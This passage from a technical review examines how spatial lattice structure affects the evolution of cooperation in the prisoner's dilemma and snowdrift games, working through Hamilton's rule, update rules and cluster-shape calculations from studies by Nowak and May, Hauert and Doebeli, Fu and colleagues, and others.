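Cooperators who live side by side help each other, but they also compete for the same few sites. A defector next to a cooperator benefits from the cooperator's help and may then take its site.

Doebeli and Hauert give a version of Hamilton's rule for the lattice. Calculations based on pairs of neighbours show that when cooperators are rare, each has about one cooperator among its k neighbours. It therefore gains b and loses kc, while most defectors have no cooperating neighbours and get nothing. Cooperators should then spread if b > kc, which is Hamilton's rule with a relatedness of 1/k. For k = 4 the condition is b > 4c. Doebeli and Hauert translate this as r < 0.2 and report that simulations roughly confirm it, but with r = c/(b − c) the condition is r < 1/3, so the agreement is weaker than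 they suggest.

Under the replicator rule, too, cooperators are compared with neighbouring defectors, not with the defectors who earn nothing. For example, with k = 4, b = 6 and c = 1, two adjacent cooperators surrounded by defectors each earn 6 − 4 = 2. Each of the six defectors bordering the pair has one cooperating neighbour and earns 6. Because b > 4c, the cooperators do better than defectors elsewhere on the lattice, but they do worse than every defector they can be compared with.

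Hauert uses the same reasoning to explain why the order of birth and death matters. If an individual reproduces first and its offspring then replaces a neighbour, a cooperator competes with defectors it has just helped. If an individual dies first and its neighbours compete for the empty site, the competitors are usually not adjacent, so cooperators help their rivals less. In his simulations, the losses in snowdrift-type games almost disappeared under the second procedure.

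Taylor (1992), in *Altruism in viscous populations*, calculated how much of the advantage competition can remove in a population divided into patches of n females. He wanted to explain a simulation by Wilson and co-workers in which altruism spread no more easily on a grid than in a well-mixed population, however far offspring moved.

In the simplest version of his model, females reproduce asexually. An altruist pays c and creates a total benefit b, which all n females on the patch share, including the altruist. Costs and benefits count in offspring. Each offspring stays on its patch with probability s and otherwise moves far away, and the offspring on each patch then compete for n breeding places. Let q be the average relatedness between a female and the offspring born on her patch. Taylor counts three effects of one altruistic act:

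- The altruist loses c offspring of her own, with relatedness 1.
- The patch gains b offspring, with average relatedness q.
- The net gain of b − c offspring displaces s(b − c) competitors on the patch, with average relatedness sq.

Selection favours the act if −c + bq − s²(b − c)q > 0. Relatedness, q, also depends on how many offspring stay at home. Two offspring born on the same patch have the same mother with probability 1/n. If their mothers differ, both mothers were born on that patch with probability s², in which case they are related by q on average. This gives q = 1/n + [(n − 1)/n]s²q. Substituting this into the condition eliminates q and s and leaves b/n > c, so altruism spreads only if the altruist's own share of the benefit exceeds her cost.

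Suppose n = 4 and nine in ten offspring stay at home. Relatedness is then about 0.64, and Hamilton's rule would require b > 1.57c if we ignored competition. The full calculation, which includes competition, requires b > 4c, the same as if every offspring left.

Taylor, in *Inclusive fitness in a homogeneous environment*, found the same cancellation on a lattice with one breeder per site. He distinguishes genetic closeness, the chance that a neighbour carries the same gene, from competitive closeness, the extent to which the neighbour's offspring compete with carriers of that gene. Short dispersal distances increase both. Longer dispersal does not help cooperation, because it reduces relatedness as well as competition. Room for the population to expand does help, because extra offspring need not displace others. A full lattice has no such room. Allowing some sites to stay empty makes competition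 between relatives much weaker, according to work by Le Galliard and co-workers that Doebeli and Hauert review.

The two effects cancel less generally than Taylor's result suggests. His models assume weak selection and particular life cycles, and Whitlock and Van Dyken (2011), in *Altruism in viscous populations revisited*, argue that the effects do not cancel exactly even in his patch model. According to *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994), Hamilton's rule still gives the right condition under local competition if relatedness is measured against the individuals who compete locally rather than the whole population.

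Taylor and Day brought up this competition in their commentary on Hauert and Doebeli's snowdrift result. Doebeli and Hauert later conjectured that in the snowdrift game it might outweigh the benefits of living among cooperators. If the two effects exactly cancelled, cooperation would only return to the well-mixed level, which would not confirm the conjecture. For cooperation to fall below that level, competition has to harm cooperators more than assortment helps them, or assortment has to be negative.

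### The local-density argument

Roca and colleagues offer a different explanation, which uses one mechanism for both the gains in the stag hunt and the losses in the snowdrift game. It has four steps:

1. An individual's payoff depends on its local density, the share of cooperators among its own neighbours, and not on the global share x.
2. Spatial structure raises local densities above x.
3. In some stag hunts, the starting share is below the threshold x_e but the raised local densities are above it. Those populations reach full cooperation.
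4. A snowdrift population settles when local densities equal x_e. The global share is lower than the local densities, so it settles below x_e.

If local densities exceeded the global share by 0.1, for example, a snowdrift population with ρ = 0.5 would settle at 40% cooperators instead of 50%. The argument also implies that a lattice should have no effect in the prisoner's dilemma, because that game has no mixed point. This fits the overall pattern that Roca and colleagues found under the replicator rule.

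The first step is true by definition, but Roca and colleagues assume the second, and it cannot hold for the population as a whole. Each cooperator has k neighbours, so adding up the cooperating neighbours of every site counts each cooperator k times. Dividing that total by k and by the number of sites gives the mean local density, which is x. On a regular lattice, the mean local density therefore equals the global share of cooperators, however they are arranged.

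Local densities can still differ between cooperators and defectors. Tekwa, Gonzalez and Loreau (2015), in *Local densities connect spatial ecology to game, multilevel selection and inclusive fitness*, define one local density around cooperators and another around defectors, and note that the number of cooperator–defector pairs is the same whether counted from the cooperators or the defectors. If cooperators have more than the average share of cooperating neighbours, defectors must have less. This pattern, called positive assortment, raises cooperation in the snowdrift game.

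The second step could hold for some sites, such as those at the edges of clusters, where strategies change. But the mean local density at an edge is not always above the global share. Suppose cooperators fill a straight band 20 columns wide on a lattice of 100 columns with k = 4. At the edge, cooperators have a local density of 0.75 and defectors 0.25, so the mean there is 0.5, well above the global share of 0.2. If the band is 80 columns wide, the mean at the edge is still 0.5, but the global share is 0.8. An argument based on such edges would predict losses in snowdrift games with a low well-mixed baseline and gains in those with a high one. Hauert and Doebeli did find gains when the cost of cooperation was low, though real clusters rarely have straight edges.

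The stag hunt part of the argument requires only that cooperators be unusually common in some places, not that their mean local density be higher. With k = 8 and a random start at 50% cooperators, about 14% of sites have at least six cooperating neighbours. The local density at these sites is at least 0.75, above the threshold of 0.65, so clusters of cooperators may grow from there.

Roca and colleagues also describe a local process behind the losses in the snowdrift game, which chance variation of this kind does not explain. When cooperators begin to cluster, the defectors around them gain more than the cooperators do, and the cooperators switch to defection. If the share of cooperators among defectors' neighbours then exceeds their share of the whole population, the share among cooperators' neighbours must fall below it, and assortment is negative. Hauert measured negative assortment in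 the version of his game where the lattice cut cooperation from a half to a third.

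## The prisoner's dilemma on a lattice

The best-known result about lattices, reported by Nowak and May in 1992, is that cooperators can survive in the prisoner's dilemma. The local-density argument implies instead that a lattice changes nothing in this game. In later simulations, cooperators also survived under other update rules, but mostly in a small part of the prisoner's dilemma square, near the corner where T is close to 1 and S is close to 0.

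### Nowak and May's experiment

*Games on Grids* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1999) describes an earlier model by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which players on a grid played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their four neighbours and copied the most successful one. Cooperators could protect themselves by retaliating against a partner who had defected. Nowak and May's players had no memory, so they could not retaliate.

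Nowak and May set R = 1 and S = P = 0, which puts the game on the border between the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game and leaves T as the only parameter. They reported that making P slightly positive, which turns the game into a true prisoner's dilemma, did not change the results in any important way.

Each individual played against its eight neighbours and itself, because a site might represent the territory of a group whose members interact. All individuals then updated simultaneously by best-neighbour imitation, so nothing was random after the initial placement.

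Large clusters of defectors shrank when T was below 1.8, and clusters of cooperators could not grow when T was above 2. Between these values, both kinds of cluster could grow, and the lattice filled with patches that kept expanding, colliding and breaking apart. The share of cooperators still stayed close to 0.318 from almost any starting arrangement, compared with 0 in a well-mixed population.

Nowak and May also placed a single defector in the middle of a 99 × 99 lattice of cooperators. With T between 1.8 and 2, this produced a growing symmetrical pattern that they likened to a Persian carpet, and its geometry gave them a rough estimate of the long-run share. The pattern is a square whenever the number of generations is a power of 2. After t generations its sides are about 2t sites long. Over the next t generations the corners grow outwards while cooperators eat into the sides. After i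 of these generations, the pattern spans about (2t + 2i)² sites, of which cooperators hold about 4 × 2i × (2t − 2i). With s = i/t, their share is

4s(1 − s)/(1 + s)².

Averaging this over s from 0 to 1 gives 12 ln 2 − 8, or about 0.318. Nowak and May could not explain why the same number also fits the irregular patterns that grow from random starts.

Self-play affects the thresholds but not the general behaviour. Nowak (2006), in *Spatial Games*, left it out and found that the range with constantly changing patterns moved to T between 8/5 and 5/3, with about 30% cooperators. His simulations on a 100 × 100 lattice with k = 8 gave these patterns:

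| T | Long-run pattern |
|---|---|
| 1.10 | Mostly cooperators, with isolated lines of defectors that do not change |
| 1.35 | Mostly cooperators, with a network of defectors whose lines pulsate between one and three sites wide |
| 1.55 | Mostly cooperators, with an irregular network of defectors that hardly changes |
| 1.65 | About 30% cooperators, in clusters that keep forming and breaking up |
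| 1.70 | Mostly defectors, with a few unchanging clusters of cooperators |

Outside the range from 8/5 to 5/3, the final share of cooperators depends strongly on the starting arrangement. It can also change abruptly with T, because each payoff is a sum over a few neighbours and the ranking of payoffs changes only at particular values of T. At exactly T = 1.4, a defector with five cooperating neighbours earns the same as a cooperator with seven. Roca and colleagues found that the share at 1.4 differs sharply from those at 1.3999 and 1.4001.

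### Straight edges and corners

The payoffs on a straight border between the two strategies explain most of these thresholds. Suppose cooperators fill the left half of a lattice with k = 8 and defectors fill the right half. A cooperator on the border has five cooperating neighbours and three defecting ones, so it earns 5 + 3S. A defector on the border has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3T. Under best-neighbour imitation, the defector switches if 5 + 3S > 3T, which gives

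T − S < 5/3.

All defectors on the border are in the same position, so under synchronous updating they switch together and the border moves forward by one column. In the b-and-c prisoner's dilemma, T − S = 1 + 2r, so cooperators advance if r < 1/3, or equivalently if c/b < 1/4.

When T − S exceeds 5/3, cooperators stop advancing and the border stands still. A cooperator on the border has neighbours in the column behind it that earn 8, so it copies a defector only if 3T > 8. This cannot happen in the prisoner's dilemma square, where T is at most 2. Interior cooperators therefore protect those on the border, but not under the replicator rule, because each individual then compares itself with only one randomly chosen neighbour.

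A defector at the corner of a square block of defectors has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5T. A cooperator can earn at most 8, so the block grows at its corners if T > 8/5. With S = 0, cooperators advance along straight edges if T < 5/3. When T is between 8/5 and 5/3, both happen, which produces the constant turnover. Self-play adds 1 to every cooperator's payoff and nothing to a defector's, which moves the two limits to 9/5 and 2, the values Nowak and May found.

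Cooperators need a group to get started. A lone cooperator earns nothing when S = 0 and disappears in one step. A 2 × 2 block grows if T < 3/2, and a 3 × 3 block grows if T < 5/3. Nowak describes a group of ten cooperators that moves across a population of defectors, and two such groups can set off a large expansion when they collide. According to Roca and colleagues, a 2 × 3 block is enough for cooperators to spread whenever a straight edge would advance. A large random lattice almost always contains such a block, so the starting share of cooperators matters little under this rule.

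The condition T − S < 5/3 covers a triangle at the upper left corner of the prisoner's dilemma square on the T–S plane, with 2/9 of the square's area. Nowak and May's games lie along the top of this triangle, where S is highest and cooperators do best for any given T. At T = 1.5, a straight edge of cooperators advances if S = 0 but stands still if S = −0.5, the value in the b-and-c prisoner's dilemma with the same T.

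With k = 6 the condition becomes T − S < 2, which covers half the square. Roca and colleagues found that these two lines mark the main change from cooperation to defection in their simulations. With k = 4 the condition is T − S < 3, which holds throughout the square, so the outcome must depend on corners and gaps in the border instead.

### Where chaos persists

*From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities* (Aydogmus, July 2026) maps where this model behaves chaotically, meaning that a tiny change in the starting arrangement leads to lasting differences. Most studies of the model instead record the share of cooperators. The paper covers the prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game, the stag hunt and the harmony game, using synchronous best-neighbour imitation with k = 4.

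For each game, Aydogmus ran two copies of a population that differed at only a few sites, and measured how many sites differed after one step and after a long time. The main simulations used 50 × 50 lattices and starting shares of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. There were four kinds of behaviour:

- In ordered games, the difference shrinks and disappears.
- In transient chaos, it grows at first but disappears as the population settles.
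- In sustained chaos, it grows and persists.
- In subcritical chaos, very small differences shrink on average in the first step, but larger ones can keep the population permanently unsettled.

Comparing payoffs at the borders between clusters also explains where lasting chaos occurs. One limit is T = 4/3, where a defector with three cooperating neighbours earns as much as a cooperator with four. Lasting chaos appeared only above this value, so it did not occur in the stag hunt or the harmony game, where T is below 1, although transient chaos did.

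In the prisoner's dilemma, a second limit falls where a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours earns as much as a defector with two, so chaos lasts only if 3 + S > 2T. Together, the two limits confine lasting chaos to a triangle with (T, S) corners at (4/3, 0), (3/2, 0) and (4/3, −1/3), which covers less than 3% of the prisoner's dilemma square. Along its top edge, T runs from 4/3 to 3/2, the same range in which Nowak had found constantly changing patterns for k = 4. The b-and-c prisoner's dilemmas touch the triangle only at its lowest corner, where r = 1/3. The endless turnover that made the 1992 experiment famous is therefore rare in the prisoner's dilemma, but cooperators can survive without it, as they do in the unchanging patterns at T = 1.10 and T = 1.55.

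### The dispute over synchronous updating

In 1993, Huberman and Glance objected in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* that individuals in natural populations rarely all change at the same moment. They repeated the experiment with a single defector on a 99 × 99 lattice, but updated at most one individual at a time. Within about a hundred generations, everyone was defecting. The same happened from any start that included at least one defector. Cooperation could survive if individuals acted on outdated payoffs, and longer delays led to more cooperation.

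Asynchronous updating hurts cooperation so much because it makes borders ragged. With self-play and T = 1.85, a defector on a straight border earns 5.55 and the cooperators opposite earn 6, so cooperators should advance. If all the defectors on the border switch together, no gaps form. But if they switch one at a time, one may end up in a gap between two new cooperators, where it has five cooperating neighbours and earns 9.25. No cooperator can earn more than 9, so any cooperator beside the gap becomes a defector if it updates while the gap is still there.

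Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994 that the survival of cooperators did not depend on synchronous updating. They also tried placing individuals irregularly and adding chance to the copying rule. The symmetrical patterns disappeared, but cooperators and defectors still coexisted over a broad range of T.

The two sides had looked at different values of T. *Robustness and fragility*, a chapter of *Agent-Based Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm, 2024), shows how much this matters. The chapter starts from Nowak and May's model with T = 1.85 on an 81 × 81 lattice and makes one change at a time:

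| Change to the model at T = 1.85 | Long-run share of cooperators |
|---|---|
| None | about 32% |
| 4% of updates pick a strategy at random | about 15% |
| 5% of updates pick a strategy at random | about 3% |
| No self-play | 0, apart from small clusters left over from the start |
| Asynchronous updating | 0 |
| P = 0.1 instead of 0 | 0, apart from small clusters left over from the start |

The straight-edge calculation explains two of these failures. Without self-play, cooperators advance only if T < 5/3, and 1.85 is above that limit. With P = 0.1, a defector on the border earns 0.1 from each of its five defecting neighbours and from itself. This raises its total from 5.55 to 6.15, above the 6 that a cooperator on the border earns. Nowak and May's claim that a positive P makes no important difference is therefore wrong at this T.

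At T = 1.3 the results are far less fragile. When the chapter applies all four changes at once, with 5% random updates, the share of cooperators still rises from 25% to more than half. A defector in a gap is less of a threat at lower T. Without self-play at T = 1.59, it earns 7.95, just under the 8 earned by a cooperator with eight cooperating neighbours. Nowak shows a 3 × 3 block of cooperators spreading through a population of defectors at this value of T under asynchronous updating.

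Roca and colleagues compared synchronous and asynchronous updating across the part of the T–S plane they studied. Under the replicator rule, the outcomes and the way the population changed over time were very similar. Under best-neighbour imitation, large differences appeared mainly in snowdrift games with T above 5/3 and S below about 0.3. Huberman and Glance's game lies on the edge of this region. Huberman and Glance's objection is serious for the 0.318 result, but it does not apply to most games.

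### Survival when copying involves chance

Nowak and May's model has two features that favour cooperators: S is as high as the prisoner's dilemma allows, and individuals always copy their best neighbour. Fu and colleagues removed both by using b-and-c prisoner's dilemmas and the replicator rule. They also used asynchronous updating and k = 8, and usually started with a 5 × 5 block of cooperators in the middle of a population of defectors.

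Cooperators survived if c/b was below about 0.15, which corresponds to r ≈ 0.18, T ≈ 1.18 and S ≈ −0.18. They made up more than half the population when c/b was below 0.1, and their share fell rapidly to 0 as c/b rose from 0.1 to 0.15. The game with b = 6 and c = 1 has a c/b of 0.167, just above the threshold.

When the cost was low, cooperators spread as one connected cluster with strips of defectors inside it. They first reached a local balance with the defectors around them, then spread outwards at a steady speed, so their number rose with the square of time. Above a c/b of about 0.06, the cluster broke into separate pieces. These stayed compact, and cooperators had at least three times as many cooperating neighbours as defecting ones. In the snowdrift game, by contrast, cooperators formed thin, branching clusters under unfavourable conditions.

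Near the extinction threshold, a cluster needed about 60 cooperators to persist, which is a typical size in an established population. A smaller starting block can still succeed if it happens to grow early. The size of the starting block mattered more as the cost approached the threshold. Beyond the threshold, even 15 × 15 blocks died out.

A straight edge favours cooperators up to a c/b of 0.25, so something else must eliminate them between 0.15 and 0.25. According to EvoLudo, defectors near the threshold cannot break through a straight border, but cooperators advance unevenly, and defectors can then invade the irregular edge. They cut off small clusters of cooperators, which drift among the defectors. Clusters that grow often split in two, while those that shrink usually disappear, because a smaller cluster gives its members less protection.

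In the b = 6, c = 1 game, uneven advances hurt cooperators. On a straight border, cooperators earn 4.4 and defectors 3.6. If cooperators fill the next column except for one gap, the defector in the gap has five cooperating neighbours and earns 6. The cooperators next to it in the new column have four cooperating and four defecting neighbours and earn 3.2, so copying between them and the defector can only turn cooperators into defectors.

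The replicator rule still prevents players from copying a neighbour that earns less. In a 1998 study of the prisoner's dilemma on a square lattice, Szabó and Csaba Tőke used the Fermi rule, which allows such mistakes. With this noise, the share of cooperators falls smoothly to 0 as T rises, instead of jumping at particular values of T as in the deterministic model.

Roca and colleagues cite the study as a case of directed percolation, a type of transition found in models of spreading. In a model of infection, for example, carriers can pass the infection on or recover, and it cannot return once nobody has it. Cooperation is similar when individuals can only acquire it from a neighbour. In two-dimensional processes of this type, the share of carriers or cooperators falls roughly as the distance from the threshold to the power 0.58, so coming ten times closer to the threshold cuts the share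 to about a quarter.

Fu and colleagues repeated their simulations with the Fermi rule and found the same overall behaviour. They did not measure the exponents that would confirm directed percolation in their own model.

### How much of the prisoner's dilemma a lattice changes

In their 2005 review, Doebeli and Hauert call the survival of cooperators in the spatial prisoner's dilemma "a robust phenomenon", but note that the range of payoffs that allows it depends on the update rule. The studies they cite for the benefits of space include Huberman and Glance's paper, whose main result was universal defection. In 2002, Hauert had made the more limited claim that space helps cooperators in a small but important range of prisoner's dilemmas, almost regardless of the update rule.

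Roca and colleagues reject the claim of robustness. In their simulations, lattices with k = 6 and k = 8 clearly raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma under best-neighbour imitation, but the effect almost disappeared under the other rules they compared. They attribute Hauert's conclusion to runs that were too short.

These findings are compatible with those of Fu and colleagues because the two groups measured different things. Fu and colleagues looked for the highest cost at which cooperators survive. Roca and colleagues judged the effect over the whole square, where a small region has little influence on the result. The b-and-c prisoner's dilemmas form a diagonal line across that square, from r = 0 to r = 1, and cooperators survive on less than a fifth of it. In Roca and colleagues' grid, 20 games lie on this line, and only those with r = 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 fall below the threshold.

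The threshold for the rest of the square is less certain, but if it ran parallel to the straight-edge line, cooperators would survive in roughly 6% of the square under the replicator rule. Even if everyone in that region cooperated, average cooperation over the square would rise by at most 0.06. The straight-edge condition for best-neighbour imitation covers 22% of the square.

A lattice therefore helps cooperators under rules that involve chance, but only when cooperation costs little compared with its benefit. This does not support the general claim that spatial structure promotes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

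As in Cohen and colleagues' experiment, some of the benefit depends little on spatial arrangement. Under best-neighbour imitation with k = 4, Roca and colleagues found similar results on lattices and on random networks. Doebeli and Hauert review work by Hauert and Szabó in which cooperators survived over a wider range of payoffs on random networks than on lattices, even though compact clusters form less easily on random networks.

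## The snowdrift game on a lattice: Hauert and Doebeli's finding

In the prisoner's dilemma, any cooperators who survive on a lattice are a gain over a well-mixed population, where none survive. In the snowdrift game, a well-mixed population already sustains a share 1 − ρ of cooperators, so a lattice helps only if it sustains more. Hauert and Doebeli found that it often sustains fewer (*Spatial structure often inhibits the evolution of cooperation in the snowdrift game*, *Nature*, 2004).

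### The 2004 simulations

According to the tutorial Hauert published with the paper, the model works on lattices where each individual has 3, 4, 6 or 8 neighbours, and populations can update synchronously or asynchronously.

Accounts of the update rule differ. On EvoLudo, all the neighbours who earn more than the occupant compete for its site. The 2005 review by Doebeli and Hauert describes the replicator rule, under which the occupant compares its average payoff with that of one randomly drawn neighbour. Roca and colleagues ran both versions across the part of the T–S plane they studied and found only small differences in the results.

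On a lattice, the share of cooperators is slightly above the well-mixed share of 1 − ρ when ρ is very small. It falls below the well-mixed share at moderate ρ, and at high ρ cooperators die out, although a well-mixed population would still keep some. Doebeli and Hauert report this pattern for both synchronous and asynchronous updating. When Roca and colleagues repeated the simulation with k = 8, the lattice went from helping cooperation to hurting it at a ρ of about 0.15.

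Some later papers drop the word "often". A year after the original paper, Doebeli and Hauert called spatial structure "generally detrimental" to cooperation in this game. Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models*, mention as a known result, without qualification, that it inhibits cooperation. The original wording is better because spatial structure does increase cooperation at low ρ, and the simulations cover only the b-and-c games and one family of update rules. Under best-neighbour imitation, a lattice can raise cooperation in the same games, although Doebeli and Hauert describe the finding as robust to changes in the rule.

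### The size of the loss with eight neighbours

Fu and colleagues give the clearest numbers. They used the same set-up as for the prisoner's dilemma, with k = 8 and the replicator rule.

| ρ | Well-mixed share | Share on the lattice | Arrangement of cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.1 | above 0.9 | close to 1 | one cluster containing isolated defectors |
| 0.1 to 0.35 | 0.9 to 0.65 | below the baseline, often by more than 0.1 | one cluster containing specks of defectors |
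| 0.35 to about 0.7 | 0.65 to about 0.3 | below the baseline, often by more than 0.1 | many small, branching clusters |
| about 0.7 to 0.78 | about 0.3 to 0.22 | falls more steeply | mostly single cooperators and pairs |
| above 0.78 | below 0.22 | 0 | none |

The extinction point follows from the payoffs around a single cooperator. With eight defecting neighbours, it earns 8S = 8(1 − ρ). Each of those defectors has one cooperating neighbour and earns T = 1 + ρ. Under the replicator rule nobody copies a neighbour who earns less, so the cooperator keeps its strategy as long as

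8(1 − ρ) ≥ 1 + ρ, which gives ρ ≤ 7/9 ≈ 0.78.

In unscaled payoffs the condition is 8(b − c) ≥ b, or c ≤ 7b/8, because the lone cooperator gets b − c from each of its eight neighbours, while each neighbour gets b from the cooperator alone. Fu and colleagues found excellent agreement between this threshold and their simulations. Below the threshold, cooperators spread equally well from blocks of 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 15 × 15, since even a single cooperator can survive, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma.

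Similar calculations account for two other features of the table. Two adjacent cooperators among defectors each earn 1 + 7(1 − ρ) = 8 − 7ρ. A defector that touches both earns 2(1 + ρ), so it earns more than either cooperator if ρ > 2/3. Above that, a pair can lose a member as soon as it forms, which fits the steeper fall in cooperation that Fu and colleagues found from ρ = 0.68 and the many single cooperators they saw near extinction.

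When ρ is small, defectors persist only as isolated individuals. Two adjacent defectors among cooperators each earn 7(1 + ρ), and a cooperator that touches both earns 6 + 2(1 − ρ) = 8 − 2ρ. If ρ < 1/9, every cooperator around the pair earns more than either defector, so the pair soon shrinks to one. A lone defector earns 8(1 + ρ), more than any of its neighbours, so it never switches while it is alone. Lone defectors can drift across the lattice, when a neighbour copies one and the original then switches, and they can disappear when they meet, but their number hardly ever grows. This explains why cooperation is almost complete for ρ up to about 0.1, where a well-mixed population would still contain up to 10% defectors.

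With k neighbours, a lone cooperator survives up to ρ = (k − 1)/(k + 1), which is 0.71 for k = 6 and 0.6 for k = 4. Cooperation need not die out at this limit on every lattice. With k = 4, no defector can touch both members of an adjacent pair of cooperators, and the pair earns more than its neighbours up to ρ = 0.75. Still, single cooperators are more vulnerable in smaller neighbourhoods, and *Coveting thy neighbors fitness as a means to resolve social dilemmas* (2011) describes k = 4 as the worst neighbourhood for cooperation in the snowdrift game and the best in the prisoner's dilemma. But Roca and colleagues, who averaged over the whole snowdrift square, found that lattices had more influence with k = 6 and k = 8 than with k = 4. The most harmful neighbourhood size may therefore depend on which snowdrift games are considered.

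### How thin branches form

Doebeli and Hauert attribute the drop in cooperation to the shape of the clusters. In the snowdrift game, each player does best by doing the opposite of its neighbour, so cooperators spread in thin branches rather than compact clusters. A branch has a long edge for its size, which exposes its members to more defectors and lowers the share of cooperators.

The premise that an individual does best by doing the opposite of its neighbours is exactly true for two players, but with eight neighbours it depends on the cost. Cooperating is better than defecting if the share of cooperators among the neighbours is below 1 − ρ. At ρ = 0.1, an individual with seven cooperating neighbours still does better by cooperating as they do. At ρ = 0.75, it does better by defecting if three or more neighbours cooperate. The incentive to defect when neighbours cooperate is therefore weak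 at the costs where the lattice helps cooperation and strong where it does the most harm, as the explanation requires.

The inference from this premise to the shape of the clusters is weaker, because individuals in these simulations copy a neighbour who earned more instead of choosing the better reply. Copying always makes an individual the same as one of its neighbours. Fu and colleagues write that individuals arrange themselves to maximise the contact between cooperators and defectors, but no individual in the model does this. Any branches have to form through differences in payoff.

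Such differences do produce branches. Suppose cooperators and defectors meet at a straight border on a lattice with k = 8, and ρ = 0.75, just below the extinction point. A cooperator on the border earns 5.75 and a defector earns 5.25, so cooperators can advance. Once one defector on the border has switched, the payoffs around it are as follows:

- The new cooperator has three cooperating neighbours and earns 4.25.
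- The defectors on either side of it have four cooperating neighbours and earn 7. This is more than any cooperator next to them earns, so they can take back the new site or break into the old border.
- The three defectors in front of it have one cooperating neighbour each and earn 1.75, so they may copy it.

Cooperation can therefore spread forwards from the new site but not sideways. The next cooperator in line has just one cooperating neighbour and earns 2.75, more than the 1.75 earned by the defectors ahead of it. If the branch breaks, a single isolated cooperator earns 2 and survives. On EvoLudo, simulations that start from a broad stripe of cooperators show the same sequence. The straight border holds at first, then cooperators grow branches into the defectors' territory, and finally defectors enter along the gaps and reduce the original stripe to a skeleton.

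In the prisoner's dilemma the process begins in the same way. At r = 0.16, close to that game's extinction threshold, the first cooperator across the border earns 2.2 and the defectors in front of it earn 1.16. But the next in line earns 1 − 7 × 0.16 = −0.12 and loses to every defector around it, so branches die at the tip and only compact clusters last. Branches can survive in the snowdrift game because S is positive, which means a cooperator makes a small profit even from a defector. Compact clusters are less dominant there because cooperators can also survive outside them, not because individuals avoid resembling their neighbours.

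However, branches cannot explain the whole loss. In Fu and colleagues' simulations, cooperators formed a single connected cluster up to a ρ of about 0.35, but their share was already below the baseline from a ρ of 0.1 upwards. Some of the break-up at higher ρ would also occur simply because there are fewer cooperators. Cooperators scattered at random on a large lattice with k = 8 join into one cluster that spans it only if they fill more than about 41% of the sites.

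The pair approximation gives a further reason to doubt that branches explain the loss of cooperation. Its equations track only the frequencies of neighbouring pairs and contain no branches, clusters or borders. Doebeli and Hauert cite it in support of their result because it also yields fewer cooperators than 1 − ρ, but this means that branches are not necessary for the loss. The approximation does not reproduce the extinction of cooperators, however, as Fu and colleagues found that it predicts no extinction threshold in the snowdrift game.

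### Cluster shape and assortment

Fu and colleagues measured the last step of the explanation, the greater exposure to defectors, with a number they call the cluster shape, γ. For each cluster, let I be the number of links between its members and O the number of links from its members to defectors. Then

γ = (2I − O)/(2I + O).

The factor 2 appears because each internal link is counted once from each end. Averaged over all clusters, with larger ones given more weight, this equals 2q − 1, where q is the share of cooperators among cooperators' neighbours. A γ of 1 means cooperators meet only cooperators, and −1 means they meet only defectors.

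γ stayed above 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma. In the snowdrift game, it started near 1 at low cost, fell as the cost rose, and became negative at about ρ = 0.32. Fu and colleagues interpret negative values as negative assortment.

That reading is mistaken because the sign of γ shows whether more or less than half of cooperators' neighbours cooperate, whereas assortment depends on whether cooperators meet cooperators more often than defectors do. If 30% of a population cooperates and positions are random, q is 0.3 and γ is −0.4, although assortment is zero. With 80% cooperators, γ is 0.6 and assortment is still zero. Since the share of cooperators falls as ρ rises, γ would change sign somewhere even if the lattice had no effect on who meets whom. In a well-mixed snowdrift population, this would happen at ρ = 0.5.

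The prisoner's dilemma result holds despite this objection. When cooperators are near extinction, they make up well below half of the population, but at least three quarters of their neighbours cooperate, so assortment is strongly positive. To tell whether the snowdrift result also holds, we need to know the share of cooperators at the ρ where γ is zero.

The payoffs allow an estimate. Under the replicator rule, the share changes only where a cooperator and a defector are neighbours, and the chance of copying is proportional to the payoff difference. The share therefore settles when the cooperators and defectors on such links earn the same on average. The cooperator on a link has that defector as one neighbour and seven others, and the defector has that cooperator and seven others. Write s for the share of cooperators among defectors' neighbours. If the seven others follow the average shares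 q and s, the condition is

8(1 − ρ) + 7ρq = (1 + ρ)(1 + 7s).

At ρ = 0.32 and q = 0.5, this gives s ≈ 0.57. Each link between a cooperator and a defector can be counted from either end, so x(1 − q) = (1 − x)s, and the share of cooperators, x, is about 0.53. Assortment, q − s, is about −0.07, which is negative, as Fu and colleagues say, but only slightly. The estimate ignores the overlap between neighbourhoods, though in the snowdrift game a calculation based on pairs gave good predictions of γ below the extinction threshold.

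The same condition shows why so little negative assortment goes with such a large loss. Without any assortment, q = s = x, and it reduces to

x = 1 − 9ρ/7,

which is below 1 − ρ at every cost and reaches zero at 7/9, the threshold for a lone cooperator. At ρ = 0.5 it gives 36% cooperators instead of 50%. Cooperators lose out here because each one competes with a defector it has just helped, the effect Hauert describes in his comparison of birth–death and death–birth updating. To keep the well-mixed share of 1 − ρ, they would need a positive assortment of 2ρ/7.

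Cooperation can therefore fall below the baseline even when assortment is positive, if assortment is less than 2ρ/7. This would explain the losses for ρ between 0.1 and 0.35, where cooperators still form one cluster. It may also explain why, in one version of Hauert's game for groups, assortment was clearly positive but the share of cooperators hardly changed. At ρ = 0.32, competition with neighbours would lower the share from 0.68 to 0.59 without any assortment, and negative assortment would lower it further to 0.53. On this estimate, competition with neighbours accounts for more of the loss than the exposure of cooperators along thin branches.

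The condition cannot explain the gain at very low cost, because it assumes that a defector's other neighbours are a typical sample. When the cost is that low, defectors are isolated, and any pair of them soon shrinks to one.

In the b-and-c snowdrift game, the average payoff is 1 minus the frequency of defector pairs. With x = 0.53 and s = 0.57, about 20% of encounters are between two defectors, compared with 10% in a well-mixed population at the same ρ. The average payoff is therefore about 0.80 rather than 0.90.

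Fu and colleagues suggest using cluster shape to tell the two games apart in experiments with microbes, where payoffs are hard to measure. Compact patches would point to a prisoner's dilemma and thin or fractal ones to a snowdrift game. The test could work when the cost of cooperation is high. When that cost is low, both games produce one large cluster, and the visible difference is that the defectors inside it form strips in the prisoner's dilemma and separate specks in the snowdrift game.

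### What happens at the border between the games

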